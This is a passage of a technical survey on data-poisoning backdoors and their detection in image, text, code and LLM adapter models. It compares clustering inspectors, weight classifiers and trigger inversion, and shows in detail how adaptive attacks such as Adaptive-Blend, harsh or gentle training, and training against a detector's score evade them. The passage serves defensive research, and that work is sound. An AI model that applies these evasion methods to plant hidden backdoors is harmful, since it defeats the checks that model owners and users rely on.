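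One test of Activation Clustering used movie reviews. The poisoned samples were positive reviews with the signature "travelerthehorse" added and their labels changed to negative, and they made up 10% of the negative class. The method found every poisoned review without a false alarm. The smaller cluster had 479 reviews, and its most prominent words included "good", "fun" and the signature, which an owner would not expect in negative reviews.

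### What SCAn and SPECTRE add

Spectral Signatures soon proved weak against attacks that left too little separation between poisoned and clean images in latent space. In the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the method was given the class to search and flagged 135 images each time, enough to cover all 100 poisoned ones. It caught no poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half in its best case.

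Tang and colleagues designed an attack called TaCT to evade Activation Clustering. The trigger works only on images from one source class. Besides the usual mislabeled images, the attacker adds "cover" images, which come from other classes and carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These force the model to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger. With cover images making up only 0.1% of the training data and mislabeled images 2%, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of triggered images from the source class, while 12.1% of triggered images from other classes got the target label. Activation Clustering could no longer distinguish the poisoned class from the others.

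The defense SCAn compares each class with the rest of the data. It treats a representation as the sum of two parts, *r* = μ + *e*. The identity μ is what all members of a class share, such as being a stop sign. The variation *e* covers things such as lighting and angle, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same distribution in every class. SCAn estimates that distribution from a small set of clean samples, then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether one identity or a mixture of two better fits each class's representations. A class that needs two identities probably contains poison. This test can expose two overlapping groups that *k*-means would miss, but it requires clean data and a task in which variation is similar across classes.

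*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) fixes a different weakness. Spectral Signatures scores samples only along the direction of greatest total variation, but the poison may differ from the clean samples along a direction in which the clean samples vary little. As an invented example, suppose that clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and that 5% of the samples are poison lying 5 units away along the second axis. The total variance is 100 along the first axis and only about 2.2 along the second. Spectral Signatures therefore uses the first axis, where poisoned and clean samples look alike, and deletes clean samples.

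SPECTRE first rescales the data so that clean samples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the variances become 1 and 2.2, and the poison stands out along the axis with the greatest variation. The owner doesn't know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the clean samples' spread with a method that tolerates a limited share of corrupted data. It then scores each sample by a blend of its distance from the center in all directions and its distance along the direction of greatest variation. It uses the same scores to estimate which label the attacker targeted, and deletes samples only from that class.

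Hayase and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE on truck images that carried a one-pixel trigger and the label "deer". With 500 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.4%. With 250, it left an ASR of 88.0%, and with 125 it raised the ASR from 62.7% to 83.4% because it deleted clean deer images. SPECTRE reduced the ASR to 0.1% or less in all three cases. It did about as well when each poisoned training image carried only one of two or three trigger pixels and the test images carried all of them. Using a weaker trigger in training than at test time was therefore not enough on its own to evade SPECTRE in these tests.

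### An attacker who controls the training

An attacker who trains the model can work on the representations directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a second network, a discriminator, that tries to tell from a sample's representation whether the sample carries the trigger. The discriminator learns to reduce its own error, *L*(disc). The backdoored model learns to minimize

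*L*(class) − λ · *L*(disc)

The first term of the model's loss is its ordinary classification error on clean and triggered samples. The second term rewards the model for making the discriminator fail, and λ sets the weight of this term. If training succeeds, clean and triggered samples have nearly the same distribution of representations, which leaves little for an inspector to detect if it looks for a difference between them.

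Tan and Shokri compared their adaptive attack with a static one that used the same trigger, a white square, on two image datasets and two network designs. After Spectral Signatures and retraining, the static attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% to 1.5%, and the adaptive attack had one of 89.9% to 97.3%. With Activation Clustering, the static attack's ASR was 0% to 1.9% and the adaptive attack's was 74.3% to 96.2%, even though the defender was allowed to delete whichever cluster held the larger share of poison. The adaptive attack hid a large amount of poison, 31% to 46% of the samples with the target label.

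However, the defender in this experiment filters the data using representations from the attacker's model, then trains a new model. A defender with the data and the means to retrain could instead train a model first and inspect that model's representations. The discriminator would have no influence on them, and the poison would be an ordinary white square, against which both inspectors worked. The results therefore apply best to someone who receives a finished model and trusts its activations.

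### An attacker who can only poison the data

Hiding from an inspector is much harder when the inspector uses a model the owner trained, because the attacker must choose the samples before that model exists. Chen and colleagues wrote of this case in 2018 that "there is no obvious way to circumvent the defense". An attacker could alter poisoned images until they activated some network the same way the target class does, but the backdoor might then fail on new images.

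Qi and colleagues found that TaCT's poison still formed a visible cluster when the owner trained with standard data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops images. Their own attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, combine two ideas.

The first technique is to leave many triggered samples correctly labeled. The attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes, gives some of them the target label (the payload samples) and keeps the true label on the rest (the regularization samples). A model that responded too strongly to the trigger, or used it as a simple shortcut to the target label, would misclassify the regularization samples. Because the attacker chooses at random which images to mislabel, no simple rule explains the labels, and the model has to combine the trigger with details of each image. Its representations of poisoned samples then contain more of the ordinary image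 content and less of the trigger.

These samples also train the model to often ignore the trigger, which lowers the ASR. The second idea compensates by using a weakened trigger in the training samples and the full trigger only at test time, when it is strong enough to overcome the regularization. The weakened trigger also varies from sample to sample, so the poisoned samples are less likely to cluster in latent space.

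| | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One picture laid faintly over the whole image | Four small patches |
| On each training sample | A random half of the picture's 16 pieces, at 15% opacity | One patch, at 20% to 50% opacity |
| At test time | The whole picture, at 20% opacity | Two patches, fully opaque |
| Payload samples | 150 | 150 |
| Regularization samples | 150 | 300 |

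### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues tested Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch and six static attacks against all four inspectors, using 150 payload samples in each attack. SPECTRE removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poison in the static attacks, and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining was at most 7.7%. It removed 6.9% of the poison in Adaptive-Blend and none in Adaptive-Patch, leaving ASRs of 69.0% and 94.8%. Before any defense, clean accuracy under both adaptive attacks was within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's 92.0%.

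The table compares Adaptive-Blend with Blend, a static attack that uses the same picture, and Adaptive-Patch with BadNet, a static patch attack. Each cell gives the share of payload samples removed, followed by the ASR after retraining.

| Inspector | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | BadNet | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 89.0% | – / 76.5% | – / 99.9% | – / 97.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% / 58.6% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
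| Activation Clustering | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 76.0% | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 78.2% | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% / 5.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 100% / 0.8% | 0% / 94.8% |

For the two Blend attacks, the adaptation gap is 63 points for SPECTRE and 3 for Spectral Signatures, but about −12 for Activation Clustering and about −10 for SCAn. The last two defenses had already failed completely against the static attack, so adapting it only weakened it. An attacker who knew that the owner used either of them would do better with static Blend.

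The share of poison removed can also be misleading. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poison in both TaCT and ISSBA, a static attack that generates a different trigger for each image. After retraining, the ASR was 96.4% for TaCT and 1.1% for ISSBA. About 56 remaining poisoned samples are enough to sustain some backdoors but not others, so the ASR after retraining is the better basis for comparison.

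SPECTRE's score of exactly zero against Adaptive-Patch is odd, because it deletes 225 samples from the class it flags, and deleting that many at random from the target class would have removed about 4% of the poison. SPECTRE probably flagged the wrong class, although the poisoned samples may instead have been closer to the center of their class than the clean ones were. If it did flag the wrong class, a better way of identifying the target class might restore some of its effectiveness.

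Data augmentation can change an inspector's results considerably, so Qi and colleagues trained models with and without it and reported whichever result was better for the defense. All the figures are averages over three runs.

The contrast is less clear on other datasets and networks. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, SPECTRE removed all of the poison in both static attacks and none in the adaptive ones, as on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, it removed none of the poison in three static attacks either, so adaptation can't explain its failure there. Spectral Signatures did better on the traffic signs, removing 43.0% of the poison in Adaptive-Blend and 74.4% in Adaptive-Patch, but it also deleted 18% to 25% of the clean samples. On CIFAR-10 with the VGG-16 network, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the poison in both adaptive attacks.

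### What the attacks depend on

Qi and colleagues removed each part of Adaptive-Blend in turn and ran SPECTRE again.

| Version | ASR before defense | Poison removed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weakened, varied trigger only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Regularization samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The regularization samples account for most of the poison's concealment, but they lower the ASR, and the weaker training trigger restores much of that loss. SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the poison when the attack used 50 regularization samples and none when it used 200 or more. The ASR before defense kept falling, from 74.1% with 200 samples to 56.5% with 450. The ASR after SPECTRE peaked at 78.2% with 200 samples, so the published setting of 150 is probably not the strongest version of the attack. However,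 retraining alone changes the ASR by about a few points, so differences of that size mean little.

Fewer poisoned samples would not have produced the same result. When Qi and colleagues cut the static Blend attack to 50 samples, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them. They also tested the static attacks with 300 poisoned samples each, because Adaptive-Blend alters 300 images in all and the static attacks had altered only 150. The static attacks were still easy to detect, and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poisoned samples. Adaptive-Patch alters 450 images, but more poison would hardly have helped the static attacks evade detection.

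BadNet's trigger differs from the patches in Adaptive-Patch, which could make that comparison unfair. Qi and colleagues therefore ran a static attack with the same patches but no regularization samples, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of its poison. Regularization samples evidently work with more than one kind of trigger. When Qi and colleagues added them to the attack that splits its trigger into several pixels, SPECTRE's removal rate dropped from 64.0% to 10.0%, and the ASR after retraining rose from 2.4% to 62.5%.

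The random labeling also seems important. TaCT uses correctly labeled triggered images too, but its labels follow a consistent rule, in which the trigger changes the label only for images from one source class. When Qi and colleagues gave TaCT the same four patches, SPECTRE still removed at least 90% of its poison. A model that can learn a consistent rule can presumably also learn a separate representation for the samples that follow it.

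The attacks work only within a limited range of poisoning rates. Before any defense, Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of 18.1% with 50 payload samples and 58.2% with 100. Adaptive-Patch works better at low rates, with an ASR of 75.1% from 50 payload samples. SPECTRE removed less than 30% of Adaptive-Blend's poison for up to 200 payload samples. With 1,000, both attacks lost much of their stealth because the model learned a strong signal from so many copies of the trigger, despite the regularization. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set could easily miss the range in which the attacks work.

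The adaptive attacks also leave some separation. Qi and colleagues used the true list of poisoned samples to train a support vector machine, which finds the best boundary between two labeled groups. The poisoned and clean samples were much closer together than in the static attacks, but their distributions still differed. Part of that difference may come from fitting the boundary to the same samples it then divides. If the rest is real, the inspectors failed because they couldn't find the boundary without the labels, and a better inspector could still detect the poison. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who only poisons data can remove the difference entirely.

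### Other defenses and other kinds of model

A defense that doesn't look for clusters can still work. Qi and colleagues tried Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses the copy to retrain the original. It reduced the attack success rate to 9.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch without identifying any poisoned samples. However, clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 81%, which many model owners would not accept.

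The two adaptive attacks are still used, including in the 2026 study by Tajalli and colleagues, but not every benchmark includes them. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implemented all four inspectors among its 27 defenses but neither adaptive attack among its 16 attacks. A good score for one of these inspectors in that benchmark therefore doesn't show how it performs against the attacks designed to defeat it.

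Qi and colleagues report results only for image classifiers, but researchers also use the inspectors on language, as Chen and colleagues did early on with movie reviews, and on code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes Activation Clustering as a defense for code models, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does the same for Spectral Signatures. Code models need such defenses because existing attacks in the second paper succeeded 100% of the time even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

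A similar adaptive attack could be designed for text. An attacker on the review classifier could put fragments of a long trigger sentence into many negative reviews, label only some of them positive, and save the complete sentence for test time. The image results can't show how well this would work, because half an image trigger is a fainter version of the whole, while half a sentence may be a different signal that the model doesn't connect to the full sentence. The correctly labeled reviews would also be harder to notice, since a negative review with a negative label wouldn't make a human reader suspicious.

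All four inspectors compare samples that share a label. Training data for models that write free text has no such labels, so the owner would first need another way to decide which samples to compare.

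## Weight inspection and trigger search against attackers who adapt

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to cluster, so they have to check the model itself for a backdoor. One way is to train a classifier on the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. Another is trigger inversion, a search for an input that makes the model give the attacker's label.

### Classifying a model by its weights

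Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and a weight classifier looks for statistical signs of that change.

1. The defender trains many models for the same task, half of them on clean data and half on data poisoned with known triggers.
2. For each model, the defender computes summary statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in every layer.
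3. The defender trains an ordinary classifier, for instance a random forest, to tell the two groups apart by these statistics.
4. The defender computes the same statistics for the suspect model, and the classifier returns a probability that it contains a backdoor.

The five statistics in step 2 come from the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mazeika and colleagues ran ("trojan" is another word for backdoor).

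This method doesn't require guessing the trigger or running the suspect model, so checking each model takes little compute. However, the classifier doesn't produce a trigger that someone could test, so its verdict comes without evidence. The method also depends on the defender's collection of models, because the classifier learns how clean models differ from the defender's own backdoored ones. A real attacker may train quite differently.

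### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change that forces each label, is a form of trigger inversion for images. For text, the defender picks a possible target label *c* and takes clean inputs *x* whose correct label *y* is something else. The defender then searches for the trigger *t* that minimizes the loss

*L*(*t*) = average, over inputs with *y* ≠ *c*, of −log P(*c* | *x* ⊕ *t*)

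where P is the probability that the model gives to the target label, and *x* ⊕ *t* is the input with the trigger attached. The defender doesn't know the attacker's label and so repeats the search for each one. If the model gives the target label a probability of 50% on every input, the loss is 0.69. A much lower loss means that the trigger works on most inputs, and the defender flags the model.

Gradient descent improves a candidate trigger through many small adjustments, but there are no small steps between one word and another. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI program, describe how two text inverters, PICCOLO and DBS, work around this. Both treat a trigger word as a weighted mix of the whole vocabulary, with weights that sum to 1, and use gradient descent to adjust the weights.

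Nobody can type a mix of words, so the search has to end with nearly all the weight on one of them. DBS controls this with a temperature τ:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ/τ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the score of word *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Suppose three words score 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, and at 0.2 the first word has over 99% of the weight. Starting at a low temperature makes the loss so uneven that the search gets stuck on real words that don't activate the backdoor. DBS therefore changes the temperature as it runs and narrows the search gradually.

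PICCOLO takes the most likely trigger words from the search and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to find the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, about half backdoored, it scored around 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Clean models can be hard to tell from backdoored ones because they also have inputs that push them toward a label. In object detection, for example, Reese and colleagues note that some image patches fool naturally trained models more than half the time. To avoid rejecting clean models, a defender has to require a stronger trigger than that before rejecting a model, so a moderately strong backdoor may go undetected.

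### How intensively the attacker trains

Early research on evading whole-model detectors mostly changed the training objective so that a backdoored network would resemble a clean one. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan and colleagues, cites the example of *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023), in which Mazeika and colleagues kept a backdoored network's outputs close to a clean network's. It also cites proofs that some backdoors are infeasible to detect under certain assumptions. Yan and colleagues propose a much simpler attack, in which the attacker poisons data in the usual way and changes only how intensively the model trains on it.

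The attacker in this study supplies a finished model and wants it to pass inspection. Yan and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a pretrained text model similar to BERT, on two tasks with two labels each, SST-2 and the hate speech dataset HSOL, which was taken from a white supremacist forum. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and an uncommon syntactic structure.

| Training | Poisoning rate | End of training | ASR |
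|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, with small steps | 0.5% | Once the ASR reached 70% | 74% to 91% |
| Moderate | 3% | Once the ASR reached 70% | 75% to 98% |
| Harsh, with large steps | 3% | After 200 passes over the data | 75% for syntax on SST-2, otherwise 100% |

Clean accuracy on each task differed by at most two points between the three kinds of training.

Yan and colleagues tried PICCOLO, DBS and a weight classifier on these models. They built the classifier from 100 models, half of them backdoored, with training settings drawn from TrojAI's usual ranges. All three detectors had worked reasonably well on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models there and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. DBS caught 69% and wrongly flagged 17%, while the weight classifier also caught 69% but flagged no clean models.

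Across 18 settings (two datasets, three triggers and three detectors), gentle and harsh training each made detection harder than moderate training did in 12. The count may understate the effect, because PICCOLO caught almost no moderately trained SST-2 models and so could hardly do worse on that dataset. Gentle training worked better against PICCOLO, while harsh training worked better against DBS and the weight classifier. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on HSOL fell from 100% to 0%. If rejected models count as harmless, the attack success left after inspection rose from zero to at least 78%.

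These attacks are only weakly adaptive. Yan and colleagues chose harsh training partly because they expected it to hinder gradient-based search, but they used the same settings against every detector and didn't adjust them based on the detectors' results. An attacker who could run the detector before releasing the model would probably do better.

### Why the detectors missed these models

To explain why trigger inversion failed, Yan and colleagues measured the loss around the true trigger in models backdoored with the sentence trigger. The loss at the trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after gentle training. In both cases, a search could follow the slope of the loss to the true trigger. After gentle training, though, the loss there would be too high for the detector to recognize a backdoor. They attribute this to early stopping, which ends training as soon as the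 backdoor works well enough.

That can't be the whole explanation, since moderate training had the same stopping rule. Moderate training probably overshot the 70% mark by more, because it used six times as much poison and took larger steps.

The loss of 5.0 is also hard to reconcile with the attack's success. After gentle training, the sentence trigger had an ASR of 74% on SST-2 and 91% on HSOL. Each success in a two-label task contributes a loss below 0.69. Even at 74%, the failures would need an average loss above 17, which would require the model to be almost perfectly certain of the other label. Yan and colleagues may have measured the loss and the ASR under different conditions, for instance with the trigger in another position. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

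Harsh training defeats the search differently, by making the model so specific to the exact trigger that similar inputs no longer activate the backdoor. The loss is then almost flat over a wide area and drops steeply only very close to the trigger, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

The weight classifier missed the harshly trained models because harsh training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model than moderate training does. When Yan and colleagues plotted the weight statistics, the harshly trained models lay far from the backdoored models in the defender's collection. The classifier learned only to separate clean models from moderately trained backdoored ones, so its output on a model unlike either group is close to arbitrary.

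The study covers one fairly small model, two classification tasks and ordinary data poisoning. The 18 settings include only backdoored models, so they don't show how many clean models each detector would have rejected. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at varied intensities to the classifier's collection. That could well close this gap, although the attacker could then change something else.

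### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI program in 2020. In each round, evaluators built a set of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams hadn't seen. The attacks were varied but not adaptive. Yan and colleagues describe one set of 420 language models with 197 trigger phrases and poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. The evaluators drew such settings from preset ranges and did not choose them to exploit a particular detector.

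The program eventually used AUC as its main metric, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in four rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 9, text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
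| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Rounds 10 and 13 had the same kind of task, but the best score for weight analysis fell by 21 points from round 10 to round 13, while the best score for trigger inversion fell by only 3. Reese and colleagues point out that round 10 had a single dataset and two model designs, which favors a trained classifier, whereas round 13 mixed datasets and designs. Weight analysis evidently does worse when the models are more diverse, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

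Detectors also transferred poorly between rounds. One team's detector for the third round did well on that round's image classifiers but badly on those from the second and fourth. However, in a controlled test on small pictures of clothing, a linear classifier that sorted each layer's weights by size had an AUC of up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models.

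Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many small weight changes in a large model but requires larger, more visible changes in a small one. They add that larger models also yield more statistics, which makes a classifier harder to train from the same number of examples, so size may not be the only cause.

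Trigger inversion held up better as models grew and was "arguably the most successful approach" in the program, but it requires far more computation. In one object detection round, existing methods needed about 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN met the limit by concentrating on the most suspicious labels and image regions.

Reese and colleagues say that attackers can alter weight patterns to avoid detection by weight analysis, and that inversion works poorly on triggers that are complex or resemble ordinary data. One team in the program used its study of why gradient-based inversion works to build GRASP, an attack that evaded such methods while keeping the backdoor effective. The high scores for inversion in the table therefore come from tests against attackers who had not used what the program learned about evading it.

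On large language models, BAIT, an inspector that tries to recover the attacker's text, had a perfect AUC of 1.00, yet the executive summary calls these models an unsolved security challenge. Much of the difference comes from the test models, whose triggers and target texts were fixed random sentences of 5 to 20 words. The concern in the summary is about triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. BAIT also did much worse against the decoys that Wei and colleagues used.

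### Fine-tuned models and adapters in 2026

Weight analysis also achieved a perfect score on LoRA adapters in 2026. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customizes a language model while the original weights stay fixed, and people share them through public repositories. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to concentrate an adapter's effect in a few directions, because a rule such as "if the trigger appears, write this word" is simple.

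They measured concentration with singular values, which give the strength of a weight change along each of its main directions:

*E* = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

where σ₁ is the largest. If an adapter has four singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, *E* is 0.7, and if all four are equal, *E* is 0.25. The detector uses this and four other statistics for each of four weight matrices, and a logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a verdict. For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. It made no mistakes in any family.

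Those test attacks were almost static, since the 50 backdoored adapters in each test used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates as the adapters in the training set. Even for these attacks, detecting all 50 adapters is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say they assume a non-adaptive attacker. They expect that an attacker could make the weight changes less concentrated, though this might weaken the backdoor, and they call robustness to such attacks an open problem.

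*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested a different method. A script wrote a one-page summary of the words most affected by a fine-tuned model's weight changes, and a large language model reviewed it alongside a description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models in which fine-tuning could change every weight except the word embeddings, and 7 of 320 clean models. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters.

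Bulut's method is given no backdoored examples in advance, while the classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues was given 100 for each model family, all with the triggers it was later tested on. The base models and the backdoors' effects also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. A detection rate for "backdoored adapters" therefore means little without a description of the attacks and of the examples the detector was given.

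Bulut also varied the attack. The reviewer found 14 of 16 backdoors that redirected requests to a new kind of address, 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain, and none of 12 that changed a single character. Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker and does not claim to withstand one. An attacker might not need to adapt much, since changing one character was enough to evade the reviewer.

Running the suspect model was a strong alternative. When the page instead listed how the model's predictions had changed on six ordinary, trigger-free tasks, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor evidently affected the model's predictions slightly even without the trigger.

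How a detector handles doubtful cases can matter as much as how many backdoors it finds. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a scanner on 22 models, combining weight differences, trigger search and activation tests. It labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Rejecting only the models labeled "backdoored" would catch four of the five backdoors with no false alarms, but rejecting the suspicious models too would leave none to use. The 22 models were a development set, so the result covers known cases, not an attacker who adapts to the scanner. Tanveer presents the scanner as a way to decide what to investigate, not to certify a model as clean.

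### An attacker who knows the score

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built attackers specifically to defeat the proposed detector. The detector tries to identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token (a word or word fragment in the vocabulary) and returns the token that stands out most.

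The raw measurements are almost useless, because they have a correlation of 0.78 even between two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in several clean fine-tuned models. Khilar also committed to the method in writing before creating the triggers for the main test, which guards against tuning the method to those triggers.

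| Attacker | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Static | 14 of 14 |
| Restricted which layers carry the backdoor | 12 of 14 |
| Also disguised the restriction | 10 of 12 |
| Moved the backdoor beyond the layers the detector reads, and disguised this | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model against the detector's own score | 0 of 8 |

The last attacker evaded the detector while keeping the ASR at 100% and clean accuracy unchanged. Moving the backdoor to where the detector couldn't find it had no downside in one version of the attack, but in another it destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models.

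The method recovered 22 of 26 triggers against the first two adaptive attackers, and it would have looked robust if Khilar had stopped there. Both attackers targeted a real weakness, but neither exploited it fully.

The method can flag a model as backdoored even when it fails to identify the trigger. When Khilar used it only to flag models, it flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. These included models whose attackers had restricted or disguised the layers they trained, but none whose attackers had trained against the score.

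At first, the method also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. Scaling the weight changes to a common size removed these false alarms. A detector that relies on weights therefore has to allow for unusual training intensity, which can cause false alarms as well as hide backdoors, as it did in the study by Yan and colleagues.

Khilar's experiments used one synthetic task, a 12.5% poisoning rate and models with at most half a billion parameters. Each adaptive result comes from one or two training runs. Larger models may be even harder to inspect. Khilar cites a study in which the AUC of a weight-based detector fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

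The attacker who trained against the score did not fully hide the trigger. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places where Khilar measured it, but another token scored higher somewhere else. A detector that returned the top token from each place, about ten in all, would have included the trigger every time. Khilar doesn't claim this as a defense, because nobody has measured how many clean models a longer list would wrongly flag, and an attacker who knew about the list could train against it too.

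## How published comparisons have tested each side

Most of the papers discussed so far tested only one kind of defense. Someone choosing between a filter and an inspector needs results for both, and has to check which attacker each defense was tested against before comparing the scores.

### How one-sided testing changes a ranking

As the first section showed, a comparison that uses an adaptive attack only against the filter favors the inspector by the inspector's adaptation gap, which can be large. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after SPECTRE filtering rose from 5.7% under static Blend to 69.0% under Adaptive-Blend, a gap of 63.3 points.

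Suppose that three filters have each faced an attack adapted to them. Their scores below are invented.

| Filter | ASR after the filter, adaptive attack | Compared with SPECTRE's static 5.7% | Compared with SPECTRE's adaptive 69.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2.7 points better | 66.0 points better |
| B | 40% | 34.3 points worse | 29.0 points better |
| C | 85% | 79.3 points worse | 16.0 points worse |

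Only filter B changes places with SPECTRE. In the notation of the first section, the ranking reverses whenever

*I*ₛ < *F*ₐ < *I*ₐ

so the range of filter scores that produces a wrong ranking is as wide as the inspector's adaptation gap. Here it covers nearly two thirds of the scale. For filters A and C the ranking is right, but the margin is still wrong by 63.3 points.

The error runs the other way if only the inspector faces an adaptive attack, because the comparison then leaves out the filter's adaptation gap. Giving both defenses a static attack doesn't solve the problem either. If *g*(F) = *F*ₐ − *F*ₛ and *g*(I) = *I*ₐ − *I*ₛ are the two gaps, then

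*F*ₛ − *I*ₛ = (*F*ₐ − *I*ₐ) + (*g*(I) − *g*(F))

A static comparison gives the right margin between two defenses only if adaptive attacks raise the attack success rate (ASR) by the same amount for both. If filter B had an ASR of 20% under a static attack, it would look 14.3 points worse than SPECTRE, although it is 29.0 points better when both face adaptive attacks. A benchmark that tests every defense only against static attacks can therefore rank them wrongly.

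### How often researchers test an adaptive attacker

The broadest count, by Abad and colleagues, covers 183 defenses from papers published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading AI and security conferences. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker. The share is lower at AI conferences (55%), which published almost three quarters of the papers, than at security conferences (67%).

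Abad and colleagues nevertheless write in the survey's introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know the defense. Their own count of 58% contradicts this. A difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap, because they describe the entry in their dataset as recording whether a paper tested an adaptive attacker. The 58% is the better figure to use, but it doesn't measure how good the tests were. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, nearly all of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation.

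The more important question for comparing filters and inspectors is whether they receive adaptive tests equally often. Abad and colleagues recorded adaptive testing and the space each defense works in (input, feature or parameter), but they don't cross-tabulate the two. They describe the dataset as public, although they say in a footnote that they will release the code and additional results only after the paper is accepted. Until someone publishes the breakdown, there is no count to support claims that researchers test one side more harshly.

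The overall figure of 58% doesn't show which kind of defense faced adaptive attackers more often. Input-space defenses make up about 45% of the 160 defenses in one of the survey's tables. If that share holds for all 183, the 58% could include every input-space defense and only about a quarter of the others, or all of the others and almost no input-space defenses. Breaking the figure down by type would also require reclassifying some defenses, because the survey puts Neural Cleanse in the input group.

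Only nine of the 183 papers in the survey report how stealthy their attacks were in the input, the features or the parameters. Without these measurements, a reader often can't tell which kind of defense an attack puts at a disadvantage. Abad and colleagues give the example of Adaptive-Blend, which is stealthy in the features but not in the input. A paper that used it to compare SPECTRE with an image filter would give SPECTRE a much harder test.

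### Benchmarks that use one list of attacks

Large benchmarks usually run the same attacks against every defense. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four image datasets and four network designs, at five poisoning rates. This removes many differences between papers, such as how long each team trained its models. But it doesn't test each defense against an attack designed to evade it, so the difference between adaptation gaps remains in the results.

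The selection rules probably also made adaptive attacks less likely to be included. Wu and colleagues included only methods that were easy to implement and reproduce, and left out those with many steps or settings. An adaptive attack often needs steps or settings tailored to each defense.

A static benchmark can still identify weak defenses, because failure against static attacks is reason enough to reject a defense. Wu and colleagues found Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures "quite ineffective" on all four datasets. The benchmark is much less informative about the highest-ranked defenses.

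Abad and colleagues also ran their own experiments, testing every defense against the same five attacks. The defenses included a filter, Scale-Up, which multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and an activation inspector, Spectral Signatures. The table gives the average ASR after each defense on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels.

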